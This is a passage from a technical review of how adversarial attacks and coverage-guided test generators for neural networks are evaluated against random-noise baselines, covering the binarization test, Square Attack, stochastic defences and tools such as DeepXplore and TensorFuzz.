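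These noise figures are averages over episodes, so taking the worst of several episodes would show more damage from noise. Random changes at successive moments may also partly cancel as the robot moves, which could help explain why noise did so little damage even with 11 inputs.

Image classifiers can have the same problem. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) re-examines a defence whose accompanying attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label rather than from the true label. If the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. Random noise would usually leave such an image misclassified, so on those images it could appear stronger than the attack.

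### Testing an attack on planted errors

An experimenter usually doesn't know whether a ball contains any errors. Zimmermann and colleagues' binarization test removes this uncertainty by turning a defended classifier into a similar one with two classes and at least one known error near each image. If an attack can't find errors there, its failure on the original classifier shouldn't count as evidence that the original is robust.

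The test handles each image separately:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last, so that whatever may hinder the attack stays in place.
2. Draw random points inside a slightly smaller cube around the image, and at least one point on the boundary of the full epsilon ball. For most defences, they used 999 inner points and a single corner of the cube.
3. Run all these points, and the image itself, through the remaining layers. Train a new final layer, called a linear readout, to put the boundary point in one class and everything else in the other.
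4. Check that the readout separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. If it does, the boundary point is a planted error, because it lies within the budget and has a different class from the image.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier. The test score is the share of images for which it finds an error, whether or not it is the planted one.
6. Try random points from the ball, about as many as the attack's number of queries. The share of images on which at least one point causes an error shows how easy the test is.

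The readout's outputs must also be about as large as the original classifier's, since some weak attacks fail only when a network's outputs are very large or very small. If the sizes differed, an attack could pass on the new classifier and still fail on the original.

Random draws measure difficulty here, so if they succeed nearly as often as the attack, a high score means little. For each image, Zimmermann and colleagues made 200 draws from inside the cube and 200 from its corners, including the corners because they greatly increased the random success rate. This agrees with the linear calculation, in which sign noise does better than uniform noise.

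The test can also be too hard. The readout's boundary can lie anywhere between the inner points and the planted error. The closer it is to the planted error, the smaller the region of errors, and even a good attack might miss a tiny region. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. An attack passes if it reaches that success rate at a difficulty where random draws still succeed much less often.

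They tried this adjustment on a 2019 defence with three attacks. The original attack left 32.32% of images correctly classified, a stronger version of projected gradient descent left 8.16%, and FAB left 0.71%. As the boundary moved towards the planted error, random draws and the first two attacks found fewer errors, but FAB still found one for every image.

### What the test found in thirteen published evaluations

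Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring a score of at least 0.95 to pass. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the corresponding defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

The lowest score Zimmermann and colleagues describe is 0.04, for a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack found no errors on 96% of the images, even though each had at least one. The cause was a bug that let some layers of the network keep updating their statistics, so the model changed during the attack. With these layers frozen and the number of steps increased from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

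The other newly broken defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must fool the classifier and get past the detector. The test has two versions, one in which the planted error escapes detection and one in which the attack has to find an error that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of them. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

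Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used the attack that pushed images away from the predicted label. The test couldn't detect this mistake because the new two-class model always classifies the original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same.

The other, for a 2019 defence based on feature scattering, passed because the test was too easy. Random draws succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the attack's high score was weak evidence that it was strong. Zimmermann and colleagues could not reduce the random success rate, even with 9,999 inner points instead of 999. If p were the same for every draw, a value of only 0.35% would be enough for 400 draws to find an error 75% of the time.

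An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences still scored below 0.95. They found enough errors to disprove the original claims, but a better attack might find more.

### Beating noise is a low bar

An attack can be much better than noise and still miss most of what a good attack would find. In the running example of a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights, a perfect one-step attack moves all 3,072 coordinates in the right direction. If a poor gradient gives the right direction for only 55% of them, the correct moves outnumber the incorrect ones by 10% of the coordinates, so the attack achieves about 10% of the perfect attack's reach.

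If the image's margin is 5% of that reach, this poor attack causes an error about 99.7% of the time, while sign noise of the same size causes one on 0.3% of draws. If the margin is 20% of that reach, the poor attack almost never succeeds, although a perfect one always does. An experimenter who checked only that the attack beat noise could wrongly conclude that images with a 20% margin were safe.

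For example, noise lowered the reward of the DDPG policy for Hopper by 216, the critic attack lowered it by 798, and the strongest attack lowered it by 2,696. The critic attack did nearly four times as much damage as noise but only 30% as much as the strongest attack.

One-step attacks have made real defences look stronger than they were. The stochastic activation pruning paper, which proposed one of the nine defences from 2018, tested it only with single gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues used many steps and averaged the gradient over the model's random choices, which reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Carlini and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method was meant to show how linearly neural networks behave, not to measure robustness.

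Losing to noise is therefore strong evidence against an attack, but beating noise is only weak evidence for it.

### Square Attack as a stronger check

Square Attack is a harder test because, as a random search, it learns from each query. In the maximum norm, it works roughly as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel by either ε or −ε at random.
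2. Choose a square at a random position and replace the changes inside it with a new random choice of ε or −ε for each channel.
3. Run the network. Keep the new square if it reduces the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, and otherwise restore the old one.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the network makes an error or the queries run out.

A linear example shows how much the feedback helps. A simpler search starts from sign noise and reverses one coordinate at a time, keeping each reversal that lowers the score. About half of the coordinates start out on the wrong side, so nearly half of the attempts lower the score. The table compares the average number of queries each method needs for a CIFAR-10 image when the model's weights are equal.

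| Margin as a share of the attack's reach | Blind sampling with sign noise | Search with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 360 | about 160 |
| 10% | about 66 million | about 325 |
| 50% | beyond any feasible number | about 2,100 |

Blind sampling has to get enough coordinates right in a single draw, but a random search can keep good changes one at a time. Real networks are less regular, and a search can get stuck where no single change helps. Even so, it can find errors that blind sampling has no realistic chance of finding.

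An error that Square Attack finds but a gradient attack missed points to the same problems as an error found by noise. Carlini and colleagues say such cases should be rare on individual inputs, not only on average. If Square Attack finds nothing either, the gradient attack has passed a much harder check than a comparison with noise.

Blind sampling still has the advantage of needing only the predicted class. Square Attack needs the network's scores, so it gets no feedback before the first error if the model reports only its chosen class. Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend an attack that uses only the predicted class. One example, the Boundary Attack, starts from an error and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. It can rival the best gradient attacks, but it needs many more queries and, unlike blind sampling, has to find and follow a boundary.

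Recent robustness studies rely on these stronger checks more than on noise. *PRBench* (2025) uses AutoAttack, whose standard version combines two forms of projected gradient descent with FAB and Square Attack. Each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which makes it easy to identify images that only Square Attack can break. *PRBench* also measures errors under random noise, but treats this as a separate kind of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses three random starts, which can help an attack avoid getting stuck at local maxima but don't fix a gradient that is masked everywhere.

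A fixed set of attacks isn't enough for every defence, however. Zimmermann and colleagues found that two of the improved attacks that still failed their test came from AutoAttack. Both had greatly reduced the defences' reported robustness, but nobody had adapted them to those defences.

### Models that make random choices

Some defences add noise to the input or switch off random parts of the network on every run. The network can then classify the same image differently from one run to the next, which makes both blind sampling and random search less reliable.

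Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) built a deliberately uninteresting defence to demonstrate this in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They were organising a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles, and its warm-up round used a fixed set of attacks. Their defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every colour value and output 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. It completely stopped both warm-up attacks that search within an epsilon ball, but it did not solve the underlying problem.

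The two parts of the defence stopped different attacks. The added noise stopped the Boundary Attack by constantly shifting the decision boundary that the attack follows. Making the network's scores exactly 0 or 1 stopped SPSA, which estimates a gradient from changes in those scores, because they hardly ever change when the input changes slightly.

Models with randomized predictions cause a different problem for blind sampling, because an error may have nothing to do with the sampled noise. Suppose a model misclassifies an unchanged image once in 1,000 runs on average. In 10,000 runs, it will almost certainly make at least one error without any perturbation, and a best-of-10,000 baseline would count that error as a success for noise.

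The sampled noise may also be small compared with the model's internal noise. Uniform noise at ε = 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per colour value. Adding it to the internal noise in Brown and colleagues' model raises the total standard deviation from 0.050 to only 0.053. The baseline would then mostly measure errors that the model makes anyway. A fair control runs the unchanged image as many times as the noisy copies and compares the two error rates.

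Square Attack checks whether each new square lowered the score, and the model's randomness can make that check unreliable. In the linear example, if every weight is 1 or −1, reversing one coordinate at ε = 8/255 changes the score by 0.063. Internal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate moves the score by about 2.8 on each run. Comparing one run on each version of the input would then identify the better one only 50.6% of the time. To be right 84% of the time, the search would need to average about 3,900 runs on each version. The problem is worst late in the search, when the squares are smaller and usually change the score less.

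Gradient attacks can overcome randomness more efficiently by averaging. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 10 runs at each step against stochastic activation pruning. For random resizing and padding, they optimised the perturbation over the range of random changes the defence could make. Accuracy with that defence had been 32.8% under the strongest attack in its original evaluation. The new attack reduced it to 0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all 10 trials.

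The same strict rule improves a random-noise baseline, but the draws that pass must be tested again with new runs. If the model misclassifies an image half the time regardless of the added noise, 10 errors in a row occur about once in 1,000 attempts, so about 10 of 10,000 random draws would pass by luck. Applying the rule again to those 10 would remove nearly all of them.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a model's randomness is stopping an attack. The experimenter fixes the model's random choices and runs the attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has another fault that needs repair first. Once it works, the experimenter can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall.

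## How do coverage-guided generators work, and what did their authors compare them with?

Coverage-guided generators look for inputs that activate new parts of a network. They either follow a gradient or mutate inputs at random and keep the mutants that produce new activity. The papers that introduced the best-known tools compare them with several different baselines called "random", from unmodified test images to a gradient search with randomly chosen targets. Only TensorFuzz tests whether guided mutation finds more faults than unguided mutation, and it doesn't count ordinary misclassifications.

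### Neuron coverage and its variants

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. In each of the paper's 15 networks, ten random test inputs executed every line of code but activated at most 33.1% of the neurons.

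An input x activates a neuron n if the neuron's output, out(n, x), exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of test inputs T is

coverage(T) = (number of neurons with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons)

The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", but the accompanying explanation requires "at least one".

Pei and colleagues illustrate coverage with a toy network of eight neurons that classifies pictures as cars or faces. A picture of a red car activates five neurons, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. Suppose a picture of a face then activates four neurons, two of which the car also activated. Coverage rises to 7/8. A third picture that activates no neurons beyond these seven leaves coverage unchanged.

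Coverage depends heavily on the threshold and the network. With t = 0.75 and each layer's outputs rescaled from 0 to 1, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of three small digit classifiers. Odena and Goodfellow rejected the measure as too easy to satisfy, citing an experiment in which 25 random MNIST images brought coverage close to 100%.

DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, makes finer distinctions. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, describe them as follows:

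- k-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage measures how many of the regions above and below these ranges the tests reach.
- Strong activation coverage counts only the regions above the ranges.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

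Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 during training and k is 4. Test outputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.7 reach two of its four sections. An output of 2.3 reaches none of them but counts towards boundary and strong activation coverage.

### DeepXplore: gradient ascent on disagreement and coverage

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job. It searches for inputs on which they disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. This removes the need for labels, although a disagreement alone doesn't show which network made the mistake. The search works as follows:

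1. Take an input x that all the networks put in the same class c. Pick one network, j, at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
3. Compute the gradient, with respect to x, of the joint objective

   Σ Fᵢ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x)

Here F(x) is a network's confidence in class c, the sum runs over all networks except j, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the change to x stays realistic, then move x one step along it.
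5. Repeat from step 2 until network j predicts a different class from the others. Save the input, update the list of activated neurons and go on to the next input.

The first two terms push network j away from predicting class c while the other networks keep predicting it. The third term raises coverage, and setting λ₂ to zero removes that term.

Pei and colleagues restrict the type of change the algorithm can make, but they set no perturbation budget ε. In most of their image experiments, the search could only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount.

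### What DeepXplore's results compare

Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to generate a number of inputs equal to 1% of the test set. They compared these with the same number of adversarial inputs and the same number of "random" inputs, which were unmodified images drawn at random from the test set. On average, DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the random ones and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones.

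This shows that the third term of the objective raises coverage, but DeepXplore was the only one of the three methods designed to raise it. The comparison doesn't include error counts, and its random inputs contain no noise.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the coverage signal. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST images with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), three times each:

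| Run | Disagreements, term off | Disagreements, term on | Coverage, off | Coverage, on | Distance from the original, off | Distance from the original, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 170.8 | 182.7 |

With the coverage term on, coverage rose by just over one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. In a related test, raising λ₂, the weight on the coverage term, from 0.5 to 3 lengthened the time to the first disagreement on all five data sets, by 11% to 178%.

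Pei and colleagues argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because tiny changes to one bad image can produce many more disagreements with the same cause. They prefer diversity, which rose in every run, but they measure it as the sum of absolute pixel changes between each generated image and its original. This sum measures the size of the perturbation and doesn't show whether the generated images differ from one another. If the search could only change brightness, a higher value just means the images became brighter or darker.

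The brightness restriction also matters for the main results. From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,996 disagreements for each of nine image networks. Pei and colleagues don't report how many disagreements random brightness changes would have found, and the number might have been nearly as high. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the search has only one dimension, so a sweep through the brightness levels would reach the same images as the gradient.

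### TensorFuzz: mutate, run and keep what is new

TensorFuzz works on a single network and uses no gradient. Its loop runs as follows:

1. Choose an input from a collection that begins with one or more ordinary inputs, giving recent additions a higher chance.
2. Mutate it. For an image this means adding white noise, and for a text it means inserting, deleting or replacing one character.
3. Run the network and record the activations of a chosen layer, often the output scores or the layer before them.
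4. If the result meets the tester's definition of a fault, save the input.
5. Find the most similar set of activations recorded so far. If its Euclidean distance from the new one exceeds a chosen threshold, add the mutant to the collection.
6. Return to step 1.

This is a random search, like Square Attack, but it rewards novelty instead of a shrinking lead for the right class.

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with what they call random search, which draws samples without coverage guidance. This is the closest any of the original evaluations comes to unguided mutation. They ran three tests:

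| Test | With coverage guidance | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers in a digit classifier | Found in 10 of 10 runs | Found in 0 of 10 runs of 100,000 samples |
| Disagreements between a 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy | Found for about 70% of images | No new ones, with as many mutations |
| Ten banned words in the output of a text generator | 6 produced in 24 hours | 1 produced in 24 hours |

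The first test used an MNIST network trained with a deliberately unsafe loss calculation. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the data set triggered an invalid number. The second test concerned quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The 32-bit and 16-bit versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but guided mutation within ε = 0.4 found disagreements. The third test used a small network trained on Shakespeare, and both methods also made it repeat words.

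The gap in the first test is too large to be due to chance. Random search found no fault in a million samples, so its average chance of finding one was probably less than about 3 in a million per sample.

The cause of the gap is less certain. TensorFuzz mutates inputs that it has already mutated, so noise accumulates. If the noise is independent and clipping is ignored, its Euclidean norm after 100 generations is about ten times its norm after one. Odena and Goodfellow don't say whether the random search always started again from the original images. If it did, TensorFuzz could apply much larger perturbations, and their size could explain part of its advantage. In the quantization test, the limit of 0.4 reduces this problem, but repeated mutation can still push many more pixels towards the limit.

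Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) found in *DeepSmartFuzzer* that TensorFuzz's original distance threshold was so small for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that almost every mutation counted as new. At that setting, coverage feedback would filter out hardly any mutations, and the tool would mainly accumulate noise. It is unknown whether this also happened in the original TensorFuzz experiments.

### DeepHunter: more mutations, and a comparison with the starting images

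*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar loop but processes images in batches and replaces white noise with eight kinds of change. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). An image can undergo only one change that moves pixels, because several in a row might make it unrecognisable. Pixel values can change repeatedly, but if more than a small share of the pixels differ, no pixel's value may change by more than a set amount.

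DeepHunter mutates images more if they still have room to change, and it favours batches it has rarely used. It saves each mutant that causes an error and runs the others as a new batch. If that batch raises the chosen coverage measure, DeepHunter keeps it for further mutation.

Xie and colleagues ran the tool for 24 hours with each of six coverage measures on seven networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared the coverage of the resulting tests with that of the starting images, which were 1,000 correctly classified test images for each of the smaller networks and 500 for each ImageNet network. The coverage figures below are averages over the seven networks, and the error counts are totals:

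| Measure that guided the search | Coverage of the starting images | Coverage after 24 hours | Inputs that caused errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k (the least active neurons) | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

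Adding inputs to a test set can never lower its coverage, because a neuron that one test has activated still counts as covered. Unguided mutants would therefore also have raised most of these figures, and comparing with the starting images does not show by how much, as a random baseline would. The paper argues that unguided mutation is aimless and wasteful, but reports neither coverage nor errors for it.

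In the quantization experiment, none of the starting images revealed a difference between the original and quantized networks. The guided tests revealed between 23 and 100 differences for one fully quantized digit classifier, depending on the coverage measure. This experiment also had no unguided run, so it isn't clear how many of these differences the eight mutations would have found without coverage guidance.

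Coverage feedback can affect error counts indirectly. DeepHunter found no errors on one CIFAR-10 network when it was guided by neuron coverage. Xie and colleagues explain that coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, so the tool kept no new mutants. Every later mutant was a single step away from an existing batch, which was too small a change to cause an error. The tool may therefore find more errors with a measure that is easier to raise simply because changes can accumulate. A control that kept mutants at random, at the same rate, could separate this effect from any benefit of coverage itself.

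Demir and colleagues' DeepSmartFuzzer replaces DeepHunter's random choice of mutations with a tree search that learns which sequences of changes raise coverage. They describe both DeepHunter and TensorFuzz as random, but only the choice of mutation is random, and both tools use coverage to decide which inputs to keep. On a CIFAR-10 network, about 1,000 new inputs from DeepSmartFuzzer raised neuron coverage by 3.51 percentage points, compared with 1.99 points for their own reimplementation of DeepHunter. Between 6% and 18% of DeepSmartFuzzer's inputs caused errors, but Demir and colleagues didn't count errors for the other tools, so the comparison doesn't show which tool finds more errors.

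### Random choice of neurons

A tool that follows gradients to raise coverage must choose which neurons to target. In *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) argue that no fixed rule for choosing them works well for every network. Their tool, Adapt, learns a rule during testing.

Adapt describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as its position in the network and how often tests have activated it. It scores neurons with a rule, which is a list of 29 weights, and a neuron's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. Adapt picks the ten neurons with the highest scores and moves the input along the gradient of their summed outputs. It keeps the result for further changes if coverage rises and the input is still close enough to the original. From time to time, it creates new rules by combining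 pairs of the rules that covered the most neurons and adding a little noise.

The baseline called Random works in the same way but picks the ten neurons at random. It still follows a gradient and keeps inputs that raise coverage, so it is very different from random noise. Lee and colleagues also compared two versions of DLFuzz, an earlier tool with fixed rules. They included DeepXplore's rule of choosing neurons that no test has activated, but ran it on a single network with known labels, without DeepXplore's search for disagreements between networks.

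The table shows the runs that used neuron coverage on two of the four networks. Each method had 10 minutes for each of 20 MNIST digits on LeNet-5, and an hour for each of 10 ImageNet photographs on VGG-19. The number of different errors includes each wrong class only once per original image.

| Method | LeNet-5: errors per image | LeNet-5: different errors in total | VGG-19: errors per image | VGG-19: different errors in total |
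|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | 3,974.5 | 109 | 5,301.0 | 265 |
| DLFuzz, three rules in turn | 183.8 | 45 | 2,131.0 | 100 |
| Random | 225.3 | 39 | 1,135.0 | 56 |
| DeepXplore's rule | 39.0 | 37 | 695.4 | 25 |
| DLFuzz, most activated neurons | 2.0 | 4 | 4,713.2 | 9 |
| TensorFuzz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across four networks and two coverage measures (neuron coverage and top-k), random choice found more errors per image than DeepXplore's rule in six of the eight settings. For top-k coverage on the two MNIST networks, it also achieved higher coverage than every tool except Adapt.

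Targeting neurons that no test has activated may be a poor strategy because some of them are very hard to activate. On VGG-19, the feature "never activated" had one of the lowest weights in the rules that Adapt learned, even though those rules were meant to raise coverage.

Adapt's lead over Random shows that the choice of neurons matters. It doesn't show that coverage feedback does, because both methods use it.

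### What "random" meant in each study

| Study | What the tool was compared with | Does it change the inputs? | Does it use coverage feedback? | What the comparison measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Randomly chosen test inputs | No | No | Coverage |
| Odena and Goodfellow | Random search without guidance | Yes | No | Faults |
| Xie and colleagues | The starting images (not called random) | No | No | Coverage |
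| Demir and colleagues | Tools that choose mutations at random | Yes | Yes | Coverage |
| Lee and colleagues | Random choice of neurons for the gradient | Yes | Yes | Coverage and errors |

None of the five papers measures how often the network misclassifies inputs after uniform or sign noise is added within a fixed budget and without feedback. A report that a tool "outperformed random" therefore doesn't mean that it outperformed random noise.

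### Why higher coverage doesn't mean more errors

Neuron coverage depends on which neurons an input activates, not on whether the network's answer is right. In the toy network with a coverage of 7/8, a brighter picture of the car could activate the last neuron and raise coverage to 100% while the network still answers "car". Another picture could reveal an error without adding to coverage, if it activates the same five neurons as the original car but at slightly different strengths that change the answer to "face".

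Pei and colleagues' own figures suggest that, in practice, neuron coverage can do little to distinguish inputs that cause errors from ordinary ones. Their adversarial inputs, which an attack chooses because they cause errors, covered almost as few neurons as ordinary test inputs.

DeepHunter's results don't show a simple relation between coverage and errors either. Guidance by k-multisection coverage raised that measure by 47 percentage points and produced 34,600 errors, while guidance by bottom-k coverage raised its measure by only 4 points and produced 54,200. Points on the two scales aren't equivalent, but a large gain in coverage can accompany relatively few errors.

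The best evidence for coverage in these studies is its link to the variety of errors. Lee and colleagues found that coverage correlated highly with the number of different errors, but not strongly with the total number of errors. On VGG-19, the six methods ranked in the same order by neuron coverage as by number of different errors. The DLFuzz version that targets the most activated neurons found over 4,700 errors per photograph but only nine different ones in total, which supports Pei and colleagues' objection to counting near-copies. However, a method that moves inputs more effectively could raise both coverage and variety without one causing the other.

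Coverage-guided testing relies on the assumption that broader coverage makes errors more likely to appear. Guo and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers published between 2017 and 2025, link a dip in publications in 2021 to growing doubts about existing coverage criteria. Independent tests of the assumption have to compare the errors found with and without the coverage signal, not just the coverage reached.

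### Why rare numerical faults may suit guidance better

Coverage feedback helps most when a fault is rare, takes several steps to reach and gives no other sign that it is near. A standard example from ordinary software is a program that fails only if a four-byte input has one particular value. Random guessing needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average. If the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte makes it execute a new line of code. A generator that keeps each input that reaches a new line, and then varies only the next byte, needs about 1,000 attempts.

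Invalid numbers in a neural network can have a similar structure. One well-known fault occurs when a program turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result overflows to infinity once a score exceeds about 88.7, and dividing infinity by infinity gives an invalid number. Suppose ordinary digits produce scores of up to 20. A mutant with a score of 30 still works, so a check for faults can't detect any progress. But its activations differ from all earlier ones, so TensorFuzz may keep it and go on to reach 40. Odena and Goodfellow point out that a gradient search has no obvious objective here, because there is no simple way to measure how close a valid output is to an invalid one.

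For an ordinary misclassification, one such measure is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, which Square Attack uses directly. Novelty is a much less specific guide, because a mutant can be just as new whether it makes the network more or less confident in the right answer.

Disagreements after quantization fall between these cases. Rounding changes a network's scores only slightly, so the original and quantized networks usually disagree only where the top classes are nearly tied. Few random inputs land in such a narrow region, which may explain why random search found no disagreements. But narrowing the gap between the top two scores would also lead a search there, so the result doesn't show that coverage is the best signal for finding disagreements.

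TensorFuzz's results in the two evaluations fit this explanation. It triggered invalid numbers in all ten of its developers' runs. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, it made about 1.8 million mutations of 20 digits on LeNet-5 without causing a misclassification, while methods that followed a gradient found thousands of errors from the same images. The networks and the limits on the changes differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that coverage feedback can't replace a gradient when the aim is to find ordinary misclassifications close to an image.

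## Does the coverage signal itself help to find errors?

The evidence suggests that coverage feedback does little to help find ordinary misclassifications and can make them harder to find. But most of this evidence is indirect. Critics of coverage have mainly compared it with gradient attacks or unmodified images, and the studies that come closest to switching only the coverage signal on and off evaluate the retrained networks instead of counting errors.

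### The on-off experiment

The cleanest test runs the same generator twice, once with coverage feedback and once without:

1. Give both runs the same starting images, mutations, perturbation budget ε and number of passes through the network.
2. In the guided run, keep a mutant for further mutation if it raises coverage.
3. In the unguided run, keep a randomly chosen mutant each time the guided run keeps one. Changes can then build up equally in both runs.
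4. Record every error in both runs, including errors that add no coverage.
5. Compare the share of starting images with at least one error, and the number of different errors. Repeat both runs several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

A third run, with sign noise, shows whether the mutations themselves help to find errors. Suppose noise causes errors on 10% of the starting images, while the guided and unguided runs both cause errors on 40%. In that case the mutations find more errors than noise does, but the coverage feedback adds nothing. An experimenter who left out the unguided run would wrongly credit the feedback with the difference of 30 percentage points.

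Comparing guided and unguided runs at equal numbers of passes ignores the time it takes to measure coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, timed these measurements for sets of 1,000 inputs. Neuron coverage took 4.2 minutes on average over nine networks, and k-multisection coverage took 8.4. On ResNet-50, k-multisection coverage took 41 minutes, or about 2.5 seconds per image, while classifying an image takes a fraction of a second. An unguided run could therefore try many more mutants in the same time.

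The papers on two of the original tools included a partial version of this experiment. DeepXplore found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements with its coverage term on. TensorFuzz found rare numerical faults that random search missed, although it may have changed the inputs more than random search did.

### More inputs, more coverage

Almost any new input can raise a test set's coverage, even a noisy copy of an image already in the set. For example, if a single neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, k-multisection coverage could divide that range into ten equal sections. An image that produces an output of 4.5 covers one section, so the neuron's coverage is 10%. Three noisy copies with outputs of 3.8, 5.3 and 6.1 cover three more and raise it to 40%, even if the network classifies all four images correctly.

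Many copies have a larger effect. If noise shifts the output by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, 20 copies bring coverage to about 47% on average, and 1,000 copies bring it to about 74%.

Chen and colleagues describe earlier evaluations in which researchers added adversarial examples to an ordinary test set, found that coverage rose, and concluded that coverage responds to adversarial examples. The added examples also doubled the size of the test set, which weakens this common argument for coverage because a larger test set could itself raise coverage.

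To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues used ordinary images as a control. On a ResNet-20 network, 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83%, and adding the other 5,000 test images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) examined a coverage measure that counts the different patterns formed by the most active neurons in each layer (the top two in their setup). The count rose almost in proportion to the number of images, and about as fast for unmodified images as for adversarial ones. They concluded that this measure does little more than count inputs.

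### Test sets of equal size

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled for size by building 500 equally large test sets for each combination of network and attack, each with a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. This correlation is 1 if coverage always rises with the share, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

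The nine networks classified images, steered cars or recognised speech, and there were 29 combinations in all. The baseline was natural inputs, with no noise of matched size. For test sets of 1,000 inputs, the results for two coverage measures were as follows:

| Correlation with the share of adversarial inputs | k-multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.4 or higher | 1 combination | 5 combinations |
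| Positive, below 0.4 | 6 | 9 |
| Not statistically significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

Strong activation coverage did best of the five structural measures, which are based on the neurons or output ranges that inputs reach. Neuron coverage never had a correlation above 0.34. Chen and colleagues explain that adversarial inputs are spread over the same regions as natural ones, so these measures can't distinguish the two.

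Two of the methods that the study classes as adversarial are really unguided mutations of road images. One blocks random parts of the picture and the other changes the lighting at random. In test sets for the steering network Dave that included images with changed lighting, the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of inputs that caused errors was −0.86. A tester who picked the set with the highest neuron coverage would probably have picked one with few errors.

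Chen and colleagues also built test sets from natural inputs alone. Coverage had no significant correlation with the share of errors in 74% of these cases. The correlation was weak and positive in 21%, and negative in 5%. But natural errors are rare, so their share varies little between test sets, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports that Li and colleagues had obtained a similar result in 2019. In their experiments with natural inputs, the number of misclassified inputs in a test set was not correlated with the set's structural coverage. They argued that structural measures may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. A measure is too coarse if correct and adversarial inputs fall into the same sections, and too fine if it has so many sections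 that hardly any contain one of the rare natural errors.

Li and colleagues also argued, in Yan and colleagues' summary, that the apparent success of high-coverage tests in earlier studies was more likely due to the adversarial search behind them than to the coverage itself. An attack that changes an image to cause an error may also produce unusual activations. Errors and coverage then rise together, but the attack would have found the errors without measuring coverage. In support, Li and colleagues argued that coverage offers no advantage over conventional methods such as the fast gradient sign method, so their baselines were a gradient attack and natural inputs.

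### Adding a coverage term to an attack

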